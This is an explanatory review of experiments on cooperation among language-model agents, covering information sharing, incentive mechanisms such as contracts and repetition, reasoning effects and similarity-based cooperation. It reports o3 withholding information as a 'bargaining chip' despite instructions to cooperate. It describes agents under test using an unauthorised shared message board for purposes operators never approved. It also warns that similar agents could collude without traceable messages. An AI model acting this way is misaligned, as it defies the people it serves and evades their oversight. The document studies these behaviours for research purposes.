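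The same comparison raises doubts about whether two other models have a settled unwillingness to share. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered every request in ten-round games, but only 55% and 67%, respectively, in 20-round games. If they were unwilling to share, they should have withheld information in the short games too, and the argument from repeated dealings gives an agent more reason to help in a longer game. They may have found the growing history of messages harder to manage. o3 answered about half of its requests at every game length, which looks more like a stable tendency.

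### What the agents wrote before acting

Each agent had to write down its private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for talk of withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They did not search for phrases such as "wait for a response", which may be innocent.

Such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's and at most 0.3% of every other model's. It appeared in no entries by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", while Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote about answering other agents first to build goodwill.

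Here, bargaining reduces the number of tasks agents finish, even if every trade eventually goes through. If waiting for something in return adds one round to each task, a task takes three rounds instead of two, and ten agents can finish only about 120 tasks in 20 rounds. Two agents that each wait for the other to send first will finish none.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the failures of o3 and GPT-5-mini reflect deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding, but some of o3's entries suggest both. In one, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although a sender always keeps its copy. The paper's sample prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't explicitly mention the copy. An agent that thinks it will lose the piece wrongly believes that sending it leaves it worse off.

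The prompt shows every agent's revenue in dollars on a board, which gives the environment some financial framing. The researchers say it has no market or financial framing, and they describe the trading language as spontaneous for that reason. What a model writes may also not explain what it does, as with the auction plans that Zhu and colleagues studied. Still, o3's talk of leverage fits its low response rate, which makes deliberate withholding more plausible for o3 than for o3-mini.

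### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original set-up:

- An explicit protocol, which told agents to request everything they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as they can.
- A payment of $1,000 to the sender for each piece it truthfully shared, a tenth of what a task earns.
- Limited visibility, which hid the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts.

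The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Payment | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
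| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output and brought DeepSeek-R1 slightly above Gemini-2.5-Pro's baseline without changing anyone's payoff. Yadav and colleagues present the protocol as the remedy for incompetence and the payment as the remedy for unwillingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division, because the protocol helped it more than the payment did even though its main problem, by their own test, was unwillingness.

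The payment had its largest effect on o3, whose output nearly tripled. In the running table's terms, the payment raises the direct return slightly above 1, so even an agent interested only in its own revenue should answer every request. It should also motivate an agent that wants to stay ahead, because supplying one of the four pieces for a $10,000 task earns the agent $1,000 and reduces its lead over the average of its nine colleagues by only about $280.

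But o3's response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, less than a perfect calculator's would have. It still reached only half of the ceiling. The share of ready tasks it submitted rose more, from 45% to 77%, although the payment did not reward submission. Mentioning the payment may have made o3 bargain less and get on with its tasks, or drawn its attention to what mattered. The result does not show that o3 cared about its own revenue in particular, since it may have counted the payments as part of the company's revenue.

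The effects of limited visibility are the hardest to interpret. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini improved, as one would expect if seeing a board of rivals' earnings had made them competitive. But limiting visibility removed three things at once, so the models might instead have benefited from a shorter prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's 15% drop could be chance, because its average with limited visibility has a margin of error of about 22 tasks.

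Developers can also reward sharing during training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained this way shared more of their private information, and earlier. Coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, but the rate of failures involving withheld information barely changed (18.5% before training and 18.7% after).

### What free help implies for the four views

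The by-product view explains help that benefits the helper, so it makes no prediction when helping has no effect on the helper's own payoff. In that situation, pairs of captive blue jays both cooperated on about half of trials. The by-product view also implies that a small benefit should make help dependable, but the payment to o3 only partly supports this. Even when the benefit is certain, an agent has to notice that helping is in its interest and then act on it.

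In repeated dealings, sharing should be easiest to sustain when helping costs nothing. The minimum chance of another round needed to sustain it was half the net private cost, which is zero here, so any chance of future dealings is enough. Under the same theory, though, agents that care only about their own revenue can also settle into trading piece for piece, which is a poorer arrangement. o3's bargaining resembles this, and it shows why a low cost of helping does not by itself produce good cooperation.

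The payment results support building in incentives, at least for o3, and $1,000 per piece is little compared with the value of the tasks that o3 would otherwise leave undone. But for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini, three sentences of clear instructions worked better than the payment. A designer who assumed that these two models lacked a motive would have paid for a smaller improvement than they could have got for free by giving clear instructions.

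Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered most requests without payment, which counts against the assumption that an AI agent helps only when it gains, at least if gain means the agent's own revenue. A sceptic can reply that refusing would have gained them nothing either, and that their instructions told them to cooperate. Their behaviour shows that some models follow such an instruction when they lose nothing by it. This is much weaker than the disposition Gauthier describes, which is to cooperate even when cheating would bring a gain.

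### Limits, and evidence from newer models

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 in a single environment, running each condition five times. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the results don't show how a model that shares readily, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, would do among agents that bargain. When the researchers doubled the number of agents to 20, most models reached a similar or somewhat smaller fraction of the ceiling, but DeepSeek-R1's fraction fell by about half.

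Newer models may behave differently, since a model's tendency to cooperate can change sharply from one generation to the next. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They did not tell the agents that other agents existed, so their study is not a replication.

Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving intermediate results. Each agent had reason to think the store was its own. Two of the agents needed each other's results. For example, one might have to multiply the digit sum of one number by the digit sum of another that only the other agent had. Neither could find the answer unless the other saved its result where both could read it.

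An agent that saves a result for its own later use helps the other agent by accident, which is a form of by-product cooperation. Some models saved an intermediate result in every run and others never did, and a developer's more advanced models were not consistently more likely to do so. Once a result was visible, another agent read it in 493 of 501 runs.

This help also depended on a single sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with that sentence, but in only one run without it. Abrahamsson and colleagues got the same two results in a second version of the experiment, which another researcher had built independently from a written protocol. An operator who removed the sentence to tidy up the prompt could therefore stop this kind of help without knowing that any agent depended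 on it.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that agents built on four models often helped a peer even though they shared no reward with it.

The most striking contrast with o3's withholding comes from an incident outside controlled experiments, in which OpenAI agents under test used an unauthorised shared message board. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The research non-profit METR published a report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August 2026. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, remarked in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) on how far the agents put collective efforts ahead of individual goals.

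The incident shows that AI agents can share information on a large scale without being told to cooperate, and that their help to each other may serve purposes their operators never approved. It can't show whether those agents would have shared in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, since nobody controlled what the agents lost or gained by sharing.

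## Whether cooperation mechanisms work on language-model agents

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether agents will give up some of their own payoff to help others when the rules make it worthwhile, which experiments on help that takes nothing from the helper can't show. They took games in which helping lowers the helper's payoff and added repeated play, reputation, a mediator or contracts. Each addition is a *cooperation mechanism*, a change to the setting that lets self-interested agents reach a cooperative equilibrium.

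The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two). The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers told each one to maximise its own total points and gave the options neutral labels, so that no model would cooperate just because an option was labelled "cooperate".

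The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the running table.
- The three-player public goods game described earlier, in which a contributor gets back half of its own unit.
- The *traveller's dilemma*, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that price. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus 2 for the seller that named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting a rival by 1 usually pays, which drives both down to 2.
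- A *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

They added a stag hunt for comparison.

Under repetition, two or three models kept playing the same partners. Under reputation, they met new partners in every round. The simpler version of reputation showed a model its partner's recent games, and the richer version also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners. In both cases there was an 80% chance of another round, and the records went back three rounds. Each model proposed a mediator's plan under mediation, or a set of payments under contracts. The models then voted and played under the winning proposal.

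### What the theorem guarantees

Contracts and mediators, as described earlier, can sustain any outcome that every agent prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition and the richer form of reputation can do the same if the chance of another round is high enough.

The equilibrium is *subgame-perfect*, meaning that the agents' strategies are still best replies to each other after one of them has cheated. It is therefore in an agent's interest to carry out a threat to stop cooperating. The proof uses strategies like grim trigger.

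The simpler form of reputation is an exception, because it doesn't let agents reliably tell justified refusals from cheating. For this form, the researchers prove only that cooperation is an ordinary equilibrium. No agent gains by defecting first, but the others may prefer not to carry out the threat that deters defection.

In the experiment, the exception also covered repetition and richer reputation. The stronger proof for these mechanisms requires complete records, but the models saw only three rounds, so the guarantee is again only an ordinary equilibrium. Defecting still loses more than it gains under the payoffs in the running table. A defector gains 1 immediately but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, over three rounds without cooperation.

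So the theory shows that each mechanism can sustain cooperation, but it does not rank the mechanisms or rule out mutual defection under any of them.

### Which mechanisms worked

The researchers scored each mechanism by the models' average payoff, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The table gives each mechanism's scores overall and for each game.

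| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Richer reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

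These scores measure payoffs, not rates of cooperation. The two happen to match in the prisoner's dilemma but can differ a lot in the trust game. There, the players' total is 20 whenever the first player invests, so a score of 1 is possible even if the second player never shares.

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts recovered about four-fifths of what the models could have gained by cooperating. Repetition recovered more than half, without a court, a deposit or a trusted third party. This is the best evidence so far that language models told to pursue their own points will give up points to help others without any enforced commitment. But repetition worked much better in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game than in the other two games. In the public goods game, a model that withholds its unit to punish one free-rider also harms the third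 player.

Reputation did poorly because newcomers had little to gain by building up a good record. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a good record brings more help than a bad one or none. The models did punish defectors, defecting against 80–100% of those that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Richer records should in theory help agents to recognise justified refusals, but they did no better than simple ones. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well.

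Contracts and mediators also depend on somebody proposing good terms. Cooperation was a dominant strategy under 81% of the proposed contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. Voting helped filter out bad proposals, so one well-designed contract was often enough for the whole group. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

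The ranking was very different in the stag hunt, where an agent only needs to be confident that its partner will cooperate. The average payoff was 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with simple reputation. A record of past choices reassures agents even if nobody uses it for punishment. Contracts were the least helpful mechanism here, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from them. An operator that used the best prisoner's dilemma mechanism in a stag hunt would add enforcement that its agents didn't need.

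### What happens when successful models spread

A mixed group of models may not stay mixed, because people tend to replace agents that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares at each of 1,000 steps, based on each model's average payoff against the current population.

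In the running table, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator whatever the mix of partners, so selection favours defection when there is no mechanism. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.1, the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by about 10.5% at each step. If the population starts evenly divided, defectors make up more than 99% of it after 50 steps, and everyone's payoff has fallen towards 1.

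When the game is repeated, selection can favor cooperation instead. Suppose half of the agents use grim trigger and half always defect, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. A grim-trigger agent averages 1.4 per round, because it gets 2 with another grim-trigger agent and 0.8 with a defector. A defector averages only 1.2, so grim trigger spreads. As it spreads, its users meet each other more often and their advantage grows.

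| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the little cooperation there was, most of which had come from GPT-4o. Under the three mechanisms other than reputation, selection removed the models that failed to cooperate reliably, and the remaining models got almost all the gains available from cooperation. Reputation has no equivalent result because its scores depend on a whole changing group of partners and can't be separated into scores for pairs of models.

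The result for repetition suggests that ordinary competition could produce much of the cooperation that contracts produce. But it depends on the starting population. In the example, if fewer than a quarter of the agents used grim trigger, defectors would earn more and take over. The simulation also changed only the shares of six existing models, so nobody could introduce a new model built to exploit the survivors. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

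Whom an agent is compared with also matters. Huynh and colleagues examined this in their collective-risk game, where six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe may wipe out all their savings. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

Suppose the risk is 90%, five players contribute 20 each, and the sixth contributes 18. The pool misses its target by 2. The five can each expect to keep 2, a tenth of their remaining 20, while the sixth can expect to keep 2.2. The sixth does better than the others in its group, but it would have kept 20 if it had contributed 2 more.

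If agents imitate only the most successful members of their own group, contributing little spreads. In a simulated population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute least. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because it contributed equally and did well compared with agents in groups that failed. Selection switched to Gemini in populations as small as seven or eight.

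Replicator dynamics resemble the larger population because they compare each model's average results across many partners. A company that runs a few agents on one project and keeps the highest earner could get the opposite result. Huynh and colleagues also found that the winner could change when selection was weak or when they removed one of the models, so neither ranking is a general prediction of which models will spread.

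### Whether stronger reasoning erodes cooperation

Two studies from 2025 concluded that models cooperate less when they reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game in which a contributor gets back half of what it gives. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps.

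They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning from four developers, running 100 trials of each game. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning | Public goods game, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
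| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without explicit reasoning. The reasoning steps in the first experiment, which GPT-4o generated itself, may also have changed its goal. One example ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

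Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into mixed groups for ten rounds. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o groupmates because it free-rode on their contributions. GPT-4o responded by contributing less, so groups with more o1 members earned less overall. All-o1 groups ended with an average of 740 points, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), let agents pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Members could reward or punish each other in only one of the groups. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the punished agent.

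The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens per round, and none of them free-rode. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time. All of the models, including those that contributed as much as people, punished less and rewarded more than people do in this game.

However, OpenAI's o3-mini showed the opposite pattern in the same study, contributing 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning raised contributions. But the main comparison is between different models, which differ in much more than how long they reason.

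*CoopEval*, by contrast, found that newer models defected with or without reasoning. Two non-reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off, defected as consistently as the others when there was no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

This doesn't refute the earlier results, because the instructions were different. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, so they measured default behaviour. In *CoopEval*, the models were told to maximise their own points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma defecting always earns more. A model that moves from cooperating to defecting there may have become better at calculating its payoffs without becoming more selfish.

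A better test of whether reasoning is harmful is whether it prevents cooperation that would benefit the agent. *CoopEval* provides one direct comparison, between Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model scored 0.63 under repetition, 0.87 under mediation and 1.06 under contracts. Without it, the scores were 0.65, 0.85 and 1.14. These differences are small compared with the margins of error. The scores measure the model's own earnings, so some of its success could have come at its partners' expense, but they show no sign that reasoning kept it from benefiting from a mechanism.

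In *CoopEval*, the models also mentioned personal gain and equilibrium strategy more than anything else in their written reasoning, even when they cooperated. If those explanations are accurate, the models cooperated because the mechanism had made it worthwhile, as its designers intended. In that case, an operator should expect them to stop cooperating if the mechanism stops operating.

### Whether models respond to the size of an incentive

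A designer who uses repetition to encourage cooperation usually needs to know how likely another round must be. Tewolde and colleagues varied this chance in the prisoner's dilemma and found average payoffs of 1.86 at 70%, 1.77 at 80% and 1.84 at 90%. These similar payoffs fit the theory, because cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance is at least 50%. A test at 30% or 40% would be more informative, since models that still cooperated there would be following a habit triggered by repeated play.

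Under simple reputation, the models' average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose. It should have risen, because a good record is more valuable when more rounds are likely. GPT-4 failed in a similar way in the pricing experiments, where it did not respond to instructions about patience.

In a study of 3,950 games from October 2026, Huynh and colleagues found that models' contributions were nearly constant. This is the clearest evidence that models can recognise an incentive without adjusting to its size. To see how the models responded to partners, the researchers placed one model with five scripted players. In some games the scripted players always contributed 0, so the group could never reach the target. In others they always contributed 4, so the group would reach it without the model's help. The model's best response in both cases was to contribute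 nothing.

No model consistently played the best response. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of these the best response was to contribute an equal share, which the models tended to do anyway. They did adjust to their partners. For four of the models, the partners' behaviour explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions. The level of risk explained at most 5%.

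Neither caution nor generosity explains some of the agents' mistakes. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B contributed another 12 units on average after the group could no longer reach its target. When it played with copies of itself, each agent usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group missed a target it would have reached if each had contributed 2 again. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

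The models did not see a running total of the pool, so some of these errors may be mistakes in addition. The models also weren't told their goal in the games with scripted and mixed partners. An explicit goal might have improved their responses, as it did for some models when they played copies of themselves. Even so, a designer who raises a fine from 2 to 4 can't assume that an agent will respond as a payoff calculation would predict.

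The goal in the prompt can also change the game unintentionally. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had three small open models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in two teams of three. Two of the models cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, including in first encounters with unknown partners. Tonini and Galke attribute this to repeated play combined with rivalry between teams.

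But the combined tournament also changed the agents' goal. Agents that played only as individuals were told to seek the highest personal score, while those in the combined tournament were told to seek the highest personal and group scores. With the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's total from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects and from 5 to 6 if it cooperates. For an agent that cares about its team's score, cooperating with a teammate is therefore by-product cooperation. Some of the increase may come from the new goal rather than from any effect of rivalry on self-interested agents.

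### Cooperation between similar agents

Many AI agents run on the same model, or on models that behave alike. If two agents will probably make the same choice, each might cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that the other will too. This mechanism requires neither a later round nor a third party.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put this reasoning in terms of a similarity value *b*. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If it thinks the other would make the same change with probability *b*, it expects

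*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

from defecting. This is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation when *b* is greater than 1/2. If both plan to defect, the same threshold makes it worthwhile to switch to cooperation.

The argument is controversial. It follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges a choice by what it indicates about the world. *Causal decision theory* judges a choice only by what it causes. One agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so under this theory defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, however similar the agents are. Whether similarity makes cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested agent therefore depends on which decision theory the agent follows.

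Kundu and colleagues told nine models that they were playing a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, began to cooperate as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score.

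In these trials, the researchers simply told the models a similarity score. When they said where it came from, the source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly measured how closely two agents' random dice rolls or coin tosses agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model that can't tell a meaningful score from a meaningless one is easy to exploit, because a dishonest agent only has to claim to be similar, then defect and collect the payoff of 3.

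Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for five models from their answers to existing tests. Scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73 in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores based on a very difficult academic exam led to only 1.02, because the models gave different answers and so had low scores. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. The higher scores helped cooperation in these games, but the models had judged themselves similar to agents that often answered differently.

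The researchers are too generous in ranking similarity among the three best mechanisms. They compare their payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages for four games, two of which were much harder for most mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, *CoopEval*'s scores are 0.77 for repetition, 0.83 for mediation and 0.84 for contracts. On the same scale, agreement on moral dilemmas scores 0.73, and the best of the researchers' other methods scores 0.80. Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models. Similarity signals were much less effective in a public goods game with more than two players.

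### Conditions outside the tests

All of these experiments used points or imaginary money, and the gain from cheating was the same in every round. They don't show whether a model that cooperates through 15 such rounds would still cooperate when the gain from cheating is unusually large, which is the case that worries sceptics.

*CoopEval* also protected its agents from deception. Records were accurate, mediators followed their published plans, and every contract paid out. An agent could not change its name to escape a bad record, or deny that it had defected. Contracts might lose much of their advantage over repetition if agents had to prove each breach.

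The agents differed in skill, and a mechanism that helps a group may do little for its weakest member. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85. A mechanism may even leave a capable agent worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result has a very wide margin of error, however, and its score improved under selection. The games did not test differences in power. None allowed one agent to seize what another owned or to do without its partners altogether, which are the situations that most concern sceptics.

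Harm to people outside the game doesn't lower the scores either, so two sellers that kept prices high at their customers' expense could still score a perfect 1. Both Tewolde and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Similar agents may be especially prone to collusion because they may be able to do it without a contract or messages that an investigator could find.

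These studies are also limited by the models they tested. The models in *CoopEval* date from 2024 and 2025. Huynh and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but chose models that companies might run in large numbers. None of the studies included GPT-6 Astra. More capable models might write better contracts and make fewer arithmetic mistakes. They might also be better at noticing when a partner's record is false, or when nobody will check their own record.
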